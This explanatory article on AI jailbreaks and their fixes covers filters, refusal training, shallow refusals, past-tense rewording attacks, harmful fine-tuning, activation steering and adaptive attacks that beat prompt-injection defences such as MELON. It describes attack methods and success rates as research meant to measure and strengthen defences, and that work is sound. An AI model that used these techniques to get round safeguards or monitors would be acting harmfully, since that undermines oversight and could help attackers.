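The phrase "the specific technique" fits two kinds of test. Anthropic might have run a replay test, in which it sent Amazon's prompts 1,000 times and the filter blocked 995 of the attempts. Or it might have run a variant test, in which it wrote 1,000 new repair requests, on codebases new to the filter, and the filter again blocked 995. The variant test would be much better evidence that the patch works.

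The size of the test also matters. If a filter blocks 50 attempts in a row, its true block rate could still be as low as 94%, at 95% confidence.

The figure also doesn't measure what happens when someone keeps trying. A filter on prompts will normally give identical text the same score, so resending a blocked prompt may be useless. An attacker would have to change the wording, and nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how often that works without knowing which wordings the company tested.

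An attempt that isn't blocked may also be harmless. Anthropic said that in the few cases that get through, the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. If so, the technique produces harmful answers less than 1% of the time. By Anthropic's account, that rate may have been close to zero before the patch too, since the company regarded the original answers as routine defensive work.

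False alarms make the 99% figure harder to interpret. The publisher could stop every request for the murderer's diary by blocking every message that mentions the book, and a filter could stop Amazon's technique by blocking nearly every request to fix code. Anthropic didn't publish a false-alarm rate, but the drop in Fable 5's score on a software benchmark after its return suggests that false alarms noticeably hurt its performance. Blocking this technique also may not have affected the 11 older jailbreaks that 0DIN had found working on Fable 5 in June.

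### The safety margin and its critics

Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 was that jailbreaks like Amazon's reach only low-risk work that the filters block as a precaution. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The filters are meant to block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as writing exploits, even though security professionals need some of the high-risk uses. They are meant to allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group is low-risk work that mostly helps defenders, including the search for vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The filters deliberately block much of this group too, to create what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which it made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

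The margin amounts to a low threshold. Suppose a filter blocks requests that score above 0.4, and dangerous requests score at least 0.7. A disguise that lowers scores by 0.2 will take a fairly innocent request from 0.5 to 0.3 and get it through, but a dangerous request will still score at least 0.5 and be blocked. By this reasoning, people will find many small jailbreaks, but few will do any harm.

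The argument depends on a disguise lowering scores only a little. A filter scores how dangerous an exchange looks, and a good disguise can make a very dangerous request look routine. A disguise that took 0.4 off the score would lower a request from 0.7 to 0.3, enough to cross the margin. Anthropic accepts that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and relies on other measures, such as monitoring, to limit the damage.

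A filter also can't easily sort requests into these groups, because whether other models could find a particular vulnerability depends on the code and on what those models can do at the time, and the user's request may contain no information about either.

Moussouris objected that blocking this kind of work is harmful. She told Axios that the Amazon researchers had asked what a normal defender would ask, and that every AI model needs to be able to help defenders this way. Anthropic's policy partly supports her. It lists debugging and fixing simple flaws as benign work that the filters aren't meant to block, but the new filter interrupted this sort of task more often. The company said it would refine the filter, as it did with the biology filter in August.

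After Fable 5 returned, its blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, which could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, according to Anthropic's tests. A user who repeated Amazon's technique might therefore have received much the same answer from Opus 4.8. If Anthropic is right that this information is low-risk, that does no harm, but the patch then adds protection mainly for harder code, where Fable 5 can find flaws that Opus 4.8 can't. The 99% figure doesn't show how well the patch works on such code.

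### A scale for severity

In June, companies and officials had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

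- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of it?

The sum of the scores sets a minimum severity level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick way to patch the jailbreak, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

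If Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique is correct, the technique provided no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0, even though it was easy to use and soon became public. Officials who believed it unlocked dangerous capabilities would have scored it higher on the first question, and perhaps placed it at a much higher level. Using the scale wouldn't have settled the argument, but it would have focused it on whether other available tools can do the same thing, which both sides could test.

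The level can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, that would have been a serious jailbreak. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same result would be CJS-0. The level can rise when a developer releases a more capable model. A technique that gets only routine bug reports from Fable 5 could get previously unknown vulnerabilities from its successor, so a developer would need to retest and rescore old jailbreaks with each release, including those it had rated harmless.

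## Fixing a jailbreak by further training

Unlike a filter or a defensive prompt, further training changes the model itself, so every copy of the new weights includes the fix. But the developer can't control what the model learns from the training examples, and it may learn to refuse little more than those examples.

### How examples of refusal change a model

In the simplest form of refusal training, a developer pairs harmful requests with refusals. A program runs the model on each pair and calculates a loss, which is large when the model considers the refusal unlikely:

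loss = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where x is the request and y_t is token number t of the refusal. A token with a probability of 2% adds 3.9 to the loss, while one with a probability of 98% adds only 0.02. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats this with more examples. Many developers follow this with preference optimisation.

Neither step specifies what the refused requests have in common. Suppose a publisher of detective novels wants its model to keep the murderer's name secret, and trains it on 500 questions about who the murderer is, each paired with a refusal. A model that refused any question containing the word "murderer" would have almost the same loss as one that kept the secret. The two would behave differently if a reader asked for the name without using that word, for example by asking whom the police arrested in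 the last chapter.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two causes. The first, which they called mismatched generalisation, is that a model's skills extend further than its safety training. For example, large models had learned from their vast training text to read Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Their safety training probably contained no Base64 requests, so they followed harmful instructions in Base64 that they refused in plain English.

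The second cause is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, as well as for refusing. An attacker can exploit this by telling the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal would then be an odd continuation. When Wei and colleagues changed the required opening to "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers, so the attack depended on what the opening said.

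They tested attacks based on these two ideas on GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 from a set based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, which had informed the models' safety training. An on-topic answer counted as a success even if it was inaccurate.

Developers have long since replaced both models, but researchers still build on the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that attacks which fail one at a time can succeed in combination, because the combination is less like anything in the safety training. The universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave described, which combined simple public techniques, fit this idea.

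More training examples can help with the first cause. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger won't remove the second, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Refusal training can also be narrow if it changes only the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1%. On the base version of Gemma 7B, the same opening cut the share from 85.4% to 1.0%.

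A base model can already complete a typical refusal once it has begun, so refusal training has to change only the opening words of a response to make the model look safe.

To see whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared trained and untrained models at each position in a set of harmful answers. If p is the trained model's probability for a possible next token and q is the untrained model's, the difference between them at that position is

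Σ p log(p/q),

summed over all possible tokens. This is called the KL divergence, and it is zero when the two models agree. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer themselves, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

This helps explain several jailbreaks. GCG's strings, for instance, push the model to begin by agreeing. Random sampling will sometimes pick an opening that isn't a refusal, and little in the training teaches the model to refuse after that. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, since people rarely write one that starts to help and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores only answers the model produces, so once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, the model gets hardly any practice at stopping midway.

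In one study, training a model on responses that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal often made it more resistant to attacks that supply the start of its reply, use optimised strings or sample repeatedly.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method has the model write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers. The differences between the trained and untrained models then spread over the whole assessment and peak near the decision.

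### Asking about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people had done such things in the past. They made up to 20 attempts per request at temperature 1, with a new rewording each time, and counted a request as broken if any attempt drew a harmful answer. They repeated the experiment with questions about the future. The table gives the percentage of requests broken, as judged by GPT-4.

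| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

Rewording the requests explains most of the increase, and the 20 attempts explain the rest. A single past-tense question succeeded for 57% of requests on GPT-4o, compared with 1% for direct requests. On many models, attempts after about the tenth added little, and the 12 requests that failed in all 20 attempts on GPT-4o must have been much harder to jailbreak than the others.

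The measured success rate also depends on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the past-tense attack's success rate was 65% on GPT-4o and 25% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The attack worked on nearly every request about hacking, fraud or economic harm, but less often on requests about harassment, disinformation or sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more words that trigger a refusal in any tense. The attack was also better at getting general knowledge than a specific text, such as a poem praising a particular event.

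A newer model can resist an old attack without being safer against others. Strings that GCG generated using Vicuna succeeded for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on the newer GPT-4o. By the same judge, phrasing requests as past-tense questions succeeded for 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o. A tester who had only the GCG strings would have concluded that GPT-4o was almost immune to jailbreaks.

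Questions about the future worked less often than questions about the past on every model, so the jailbreak doesn't work just because the wording changed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat history as harmless. They found some support for the second explanation in OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they answer. In successful jailbreaks, the summary of the reasoning described the question as possibly harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was about the past.

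### Training on the missing examples

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to patch GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense questions, each paired with a short refusal. The researchers made the questions from 50 of the requests and kept the other 50 for testing. They also sent the models 100 harmless requests on similar topics to measure wrongful refusals.

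| Share of refusals in the training data | Harmful requests broken by the past tense | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The smallest dose seems to offer the best trade-off, since it removed about two thirds of the attack's successes and raised wrongful refusals by only three percentage points. The next dose stopped the attack on all 50 test requests, but the model then refused more than a fifth of the harmless ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that more data could improve this trade-off. With only 50 test requests, the attack's true success rate could be as high as about 6% even if none of the attempts succeeded.

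The experiment is good evidence that the original training had left out this kind of example. It is also a variant test, because the test requests were new. But the same model reworded the test requests and the training examples, in the same kind of way. The paper doesn't report whether the patched models resisted questions about the future, which had worked for 25% of requests on the original model. Nobody who knew about the patch tried to get around it.

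The patch may also cause more wrongful refusals than the table suggests. The harmless requests were a standard set and not questions about history, which the patched model is probably most likely to refuse wrongly. If the publisher trains its model to refuse "Whom did the police arrest?", the model may also refuse to say what happened in chapter one, because that is also a question about the past. And a reader could still ask about the ending in the future tense, for example "Who will be in prison in the sequel?"

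### Whether the past tense still works

The study first appeared in July 2024, so developers have had time to add the missing examples. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on 11 models, including several from 2025, with one attempt at each of the original study's 100 requests. The past tense worked on 52% of requests for GPT-4o, close to the 57% in the original study. It worked on 56% for GPT-5, 65% for o3 and 73% for o4-mini. Seven other jailbreak methods, such as encoded requests and role-play, worked on only 1–9% of requests for o3.

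These figures probably overstate the danger. The judge received only the answer and counted as harmful anything that someone could plausibly misuse, which may have included ordinary history. Xu and colleagues also don't report how often the same requests worked in the present tense. Past-tense questions clearly drew more answers from o3 than the other attacks did, but it is less clear how many of those answers would have helped a criminal. Still, nothing in the results suggests that OpenAI had fixed the problem by the time it released GPT-5.

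Said and Sani (2025) did compare the tenses in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*. They wrote 60 requests based on threats in Nigeria, from local kinds of fraud to homemade guns, and put each into several tenses in both English and Hausa, a West African language. The table gives the percentage of answers that an AI judge marked as unsafe, with the two languages combined.

| Model | Present | Past | Future |
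|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54.2 | 84.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.0 | 87.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.8 | 81.7 | 33.3 |

Many of these requests were mild, such as how to cheat in an exam, which is probably why more than half succeeded even in the present tense. The rates therefore aren't comparable with those from 2024. But the past tense made an unsafe answer more likely on all three models, each from a different company. The judge agreed with human experts on 86.7% of a sample of 270 answers, and most of its errors were unsafe answers it missed.

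Said and Sani also found signs that developers had worked on another weakness, requests translated into languages with little training data. Research they cite found in 2023 that such translations got past GPT-4 79% of the time. In their tests, Claude Opus 4.5 gave safe answers more often in Hausa (44.6%) than in English (37.1%), though GPT-5.1 was still worse in Hausa (30.8% against 45.4%). They suspect that published attacks had become training data. If so, it is odd that the past tense, which was just as public, still worked so well. Claude may also have refused more in Hausa because its interpretation of the question was less certain.

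*PAST2HARM* found the same gap in three image generators. Rewording a request once in the past tense worked 33.8% of the time on average, and a program that kept adding historical detail after each refusal raised this to 62.3%. The paper suggests that the cause is safety training data made up overwhelmingly of present-tense requests.

### Training meant to cover more

Adding examples for every new rewording is a slow way to make a model safe, so researchers have looked for training that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. One approach is adversarial training, in which a program attacks the model during training and the model learns to refuse the attacks that succeed.

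R2D2, the last model in the past-tense table, was adversarially trained against the nonsense strings that GCG produces. It answered 98% of requests reworded in the past tense and 94% in the future tense, more than any other model in the study. The training had evidently not taught it to refuse a request phrased as a plain question about history. But R2D2 also answered 23% of direct requests, so it was a weak model to begin with, and a better one might have gained more from the same training.

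Two newer methods work on a model's internal representations. Latent adversarial training disturbs those representations during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway, so developers don't have to find a prompt that causes the disturbance. Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, train the model so that the representations behind harmful output no longer lead to a usable answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that rejecting harmful outputs seems easier than covering every input that could produce them, but they didn't test either method on past-tense questions.

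*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. One version, which trains on the text of the responses, cut the attack success rate on a set of clearly harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but also made the model substantially less helpful with harmless requests. A second version, which trains the model's internal representations to match instead, stopped far fewer jailbreaks but sometimes made the model slightly more helpful. The paper's speculative explanation is that the model had learned to recognise unsafe prompts less often but with fewer false alarms.

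#### Reasoning about the rules first

Another approach is to have the model reason about a written policy before it answers. OpenAI trained its o1 models to reason about its usage policies and reported large improvements on its hardest jailbreak tests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's attack still succeeded within 20 attempts on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview with GPT-4 as the judge, but on only 50% for each model with Llama 3 70B as the judge.

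The o1 models' answers were often less useful to an attacker than those of earlier models. For instance, a model asked for a harmful article might give general advice on how to write one. Reasoning about the policy may therefore have reduced the harm per answer more than the number of answers. OpenAI's filter in front of the o1 models blocked 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones. The filter and the model were thus both weaker against past-tense requests, and a second layer of defence adds less protection when it shares a weakness with the first.

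Xu and colleagues found a sharper version of the same pattern in o3, a later reasoning model. It resisted the seven attacks that mostly look like attacks but answered most past-tense questions, which look like history homework. When the researchers had models act as filters for each other's copies, the past-tense questions got through 75% of the time on average, compared with 2% for harmful requests hidden in computer code. GPT-5's stated reason for one decision was that a question about extortion in history suggested an academic interest.

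That judgment is reasonable, since most people who ask such questions probably are curious about history. So better reasoning about a user's intent won't necessarily fix the problem. The model would have to consider how its answer could be used, whoever is asking.

#### Longer conversations

A fix that holds for single messages may also fail over a conversation. Cisco tested 15 closed models with single-message and multi-turn attacks. The attack success rate rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% over several turns for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. It rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but fell for three of Amazon's Nova models. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was about 45 points lower with reasoning turned on, which is some evidence that reasoning before answering helps, though from only one model.

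Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested whole models, so its results don't show which kind of training held up. But they show that a single-message score can miss most of the risk. A developer that tested a new round of refusal training only on single messages would have rated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about equally safe.

#### Starting earlier

Developers can also make a model safer before refusal training, by filtering or rewriting the text it first learns from. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) tested how well this safety survives removing the refusal direction from a model's representations. Models with only refusal training were the most fragile, while those that combined filtered text, rewritten text and labels for unsafe content partly withstood the removal. Removing the direction requires access to the model's internals, so the result matters mainly for models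 that anyone can download. Safety pretraining also isn't much use as a patch, because a developer can't retrain a model from scratch each time someone reports a jailbreak.

### Editing a model directly

Instead of training on many examples, a developer can try to alter the part of the model that produces the unwanted behaviour. In one such method, called task-vector negation, the developer trains a copy of the model to behave badly, works out how its weights changed, and moves the original weights the opposite way:

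new weights = θ − λ(θ_bad − θ),

where θ stands for the original weights, θ_bad for those of the badly behaved copy, and λ sets the strength of the edit.

*ShieldBench* tests whether the effects of this and five other ways of editing weights last under realistic use. It runs the edited models with both greedy decoding (temperature zero) and random sampling. Testing with sampling is important because most chat services sample, while many safety tests use only greedy decoding. The main finding is that whether an effect lasts depends critically on the geometry of the weights, roughly the directions in which an edit moves them. A developer therefore can't assume that an edit that lasts on one model will last on another.

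Another option is to leave the weights alone and change the model's internal numbers, or activations, while it runs. This is called activation steering. If h is the model's representation of a prompt and v is the refusal direction, the steered model continues from

h + λv

instead of h, which makes a refusal more likely.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured the side effects of four such methods. They needed real failures to repair, so they sent 15,314 prompts to eight open models, and picked 50 cases per model in which the model had clearly given harmful help. For each case, another AI model wrote 29 similar prompts:

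- 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and versions with spelling mistakes;
- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure as the original;
- 5 harmless prompts that reused its most alarming words.

A good patch should make the model refuse the original and the first group but answer the other two. The researchers tried the methods on four of the models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. The simplest method, AST, adds the refusal direction for every prompt. CAST adds it only when the activations match certain patterns, AdaSteer varies how strongly it is added based on how harmful the prompt seems, and AlphaSteer learns an adjustment designed not to affect harmless prompts. The table shows results averaged over the four models. The last column gives the change in accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

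| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |
| AST | 90.3% | 51.6% | −16.5 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.4% | −1.3 |

AST refused the largest share of harmful prompts, but largely by refusing anything similar, including harmless prompts. On Gemma 3 4B, it answered only 28.4% of the harmless prompts. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer better balanced refusing harmful prompts with answering harmless ones, though each still let through between about a seventh and a fifth of the harmful prompts on average.

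A developer who checks only a general test such as MMLU can miss this damage. CAST lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but it lowered the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered by 26.3 points. The kind of damage also varied. With AlphaSteer, the same model rarely refused harmless prompts for containing alarming words, but often refused them for having the same structure as a harmful one.

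The first row of the table shows that even without steering, the models refused 30% of the harmful prompts, although each prompt closely resembled one that had just worked. If a tester tries a few rewordings after a patch and some fail, those might have failed without the patch too.

An automatic classifier identified refusals, and its labels matched people's 92.6% of the time. The harmful variants were also fairly mild, since a spelling mistake is a much smaller change than a new line of attack. The four methods might do worse against someone trying to beat them. Canesse and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how a large number of such repairs would interact on one model, where each might add its own wrongful refusals.

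### How later training can undo refusals

A fix in the weights lasts only as long as the weights stay the same. Companies fine-tune models on their own data, and developers train old models further to make new versions. Research from 2023, cited by Qi and colleagues, found that fine-tuning a model on entirely harmless data can make it less safe.

Their account of shallow refusals suggests why. Most of the protection lies in the first few tokens, and ordinary training data is full of answers that start helping immediately. Suppose the detective publisher fine-tunes its model on 10,000 friendly replies to readers. None of them reveals a murderer, but the model learns from them to start by being helpful, and once it has started a reply that way, it may go on to reveal one.

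Deliberate attacks show how fast this can happen. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then measured how often it gave harmful answers to other requests. The training took only a few steps, each a single update to the weights.

| Training steps | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

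The probabilities of the first few tokens changed far more than those of later ones. Six training steps couldn't have taught the model much about crime, so it must already have had the knowledge it was refusing to share. Llama 2 is an old model, but later work has found more ways to remove refusals through fine-tuning. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can efficiently teach a model to be susceptible to jailbreaks.

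It is hard to say how well newer models resist tampering, because studies have used different data, measures and tampering methods. *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to fix this with a common set of tests for accidental and deliberate damage. It also measures how useful the model remains, since a model broken by tampering might look safe only because it no longer answers anything well.

Testers can also miss the damage if they turn sampling off. *The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* examined Booster, a defence meant to make refusals survive harmful fine-tuning. After an attack, the defended model still looked safe under greedy decoding but proved unsafe under sampling. The fine-tuning had moved probability away from refusals, but not enough to make anything else the most likely choice.

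For example, if fine-tuning cuts the probability of a first token that begins a refusal from 98% to 51%, a test at temperature zero will show no change, but nearly half of the replies at temperature 1 will start with a different token.

Qi and colleagues tried to protect the opening directly, with a version of fine-tuning that penalises large changes to the probabilities of the first few tokens and leaves later ones freer to change. This made harmful fine-tuning less effective. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this method, because it controls the training program. The method doesn't protect a model that anyone can download, because an attacker can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

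## Whether attackers find a way round a fix, and at what cost

An attacker whose jailbreak stops working can look for another, so a patch's usefulness depends on how hard the next jailbreak is to find. Researchers disagree about how hard that is.

Some think patches mostly cause displacement: the attacker switches to another wording, topic or model and soon gets the same help as before. Schulhoff's remark that you can't patch a brain expresses this view. Others think patches add up to hardening. Every fix closes some easy routes, so the next attack takes longer, costs more and gives the provider more chances to catch the attacker. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a post by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reporting and fixing vulnerabilities is making each generation of AI systems more robust, though many of the problems still have no technical solution. Adam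 Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

Both sides can accept that determined experts still break nearly every system. They differ on whether the cheap routes run out.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best evidence that attackers can find a way round a fix comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

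The original tests had typically used a fixed list of old attacks, or a general search program with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues' attacks learned from the defended system's replies. Their main search program worked in a loop:

1. An AI model reads some earlier attempts, with their results, and writes eight new ones.
2. The program tries each of them on the defended system.
3. A second model scores from 1 to 10 how close each attempt came to succeeding.
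4. The program keeps a varied set of the best attempts and starts again, up to a limit of 800 queries.

The table shows seven of the defences protecting an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent did simulated office work while the attacker planted instructions in the material it read. The "prepared attack" is a standard text supplied with the benchmark. The median includes only cases where the search succeeded.

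| Defence | Prepared attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
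| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt, and the others are separate checks on what the agent reads or does.

The remaining five defences did no better. The search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, from a reported 2% to 96%. An attacking model trained by trial and error succeeded 98% of the time against Zhou, Li and Wang's optimised string, and every time against circuit breakers and StruQ, another training-based defence. The same method made a model protected by Data Sentinel, which uses a test kept secret from the attacker, do a different task with over 80% accuracy.

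The prepared attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. Anyone who tested a new defence on that model with the prepared attack would have credited the defence with a perfect score that the model already had without it.

The attack also succeeded more often when the attacking model had a description of the defence. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same suspicious action both times. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without this description. With it, the attacking model wrote instructions that applied only during the real task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

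Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The more than 500 participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it handled their text, and together they beat every challenge. People and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each, while the program succeeded on 69%. The best participant among those who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. AI may close the gap between the program and people, since *Claudini* (2026) reports that automated research has discovered state-of-the-art algorithms for attacking language models.

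These results show that the 12 defences can be beaten, but they are weaker evidence about jailbreaks of commercial chat services. Only two of the defences, the optimised string and circuit breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks; the other ten guard against prompt injection. When the search attacked a filter, it also had access to the filter's confidence score, which few outsiders would have. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken and said they were not measuring how hard that was.

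Their table does give some evidence of how much extra work the defences make for attackers. The two prompt edits raised the median number of queries by about one. PIGuard raised it from 13 to 46 and stopped 29% of the searches, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. A program can easily make 33 extra queries.

Defenses had mixed results in the contest. On one task, MELON cut the share of successful entries against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. On another, entries against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Participants chose how much effort to put into each challenge, so both comparisons are imprecise, but only MELON appears to have made attacks harder.

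### Expert hours per universal jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the effort by recording how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that gets a system to answer about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

In its December 2025 report, AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to jailbreak the older one for help with biological misuse, by finding and applying a publicly known attack. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

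This is the clearest published sign of hardening, though it rests on two systems and one topic, biological misuse. That topic is among those developers defend most heavily, so the hardening may not extend to others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different companies, jailbreaking took from about 30 minutes to five hours.

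Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking, and his team keeps getting better. The 40-fold rise therefore probably understates the improvement, because the team would have needed even longer on the newer system with the skills it had six months earlier. Outside attackers also improve, which limits how much a developer can rely on the result.

Models haven't become much harder to attack just by becoming more capable. AISI compared models' scores on graduate-level science questions with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. AISI and Davies credit the gains in resistance mainly to companies' spending on extra training, filters and the search for jailbreaks. If so, resistance should stop improving when a company stops spending on them.

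More recent results come from cybersecurity, where progress is harder to see. In 2026, AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak also worked on tasks the model carried out over many steps.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to OpenAI's safety document as summarized in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post from the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the jailbreaks AISI reported.

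Displacement predicts a new jailbreak in every round, but that result is also consistent with hardening if each round took AISI longer than the last. The hours spent on each round would be better evidence than the number of jailbreaks.

### What a jailbreak cost in July 2026

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI measure cost in dollars. They broke common jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, such as a role to play, an encoding or a follow-up message. They expected providers to have patched popular prompts, so instead of copying those word for word, they wrote new versions using the same techniques.

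They made 1,500 combinations of these blocks, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 by an experienced attacker. They tested each one on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

1. Each combination got eight requests per area. It stayed in the test for an area only if it worked on at least half of them.
2. The survivors got 24 new requests in that area and again had to succeed on half.
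3. Those still left got the full set of 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 if one exists |
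| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 if one exists |

The first two costs are the spending on queries divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to check that it is reliable, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of trying combinations one at a time and stopping at the first that passes. Near-duplicates also count for less in this estimate. In areas where random search had found any jailbreaks, the estimates were $102–206 per area for Grok and $307–581 for Gemini. The estimates for Gemini were above the headline figure of under $300 in each of these areas, and about twice that figure in cyber, but the models ranked the same.

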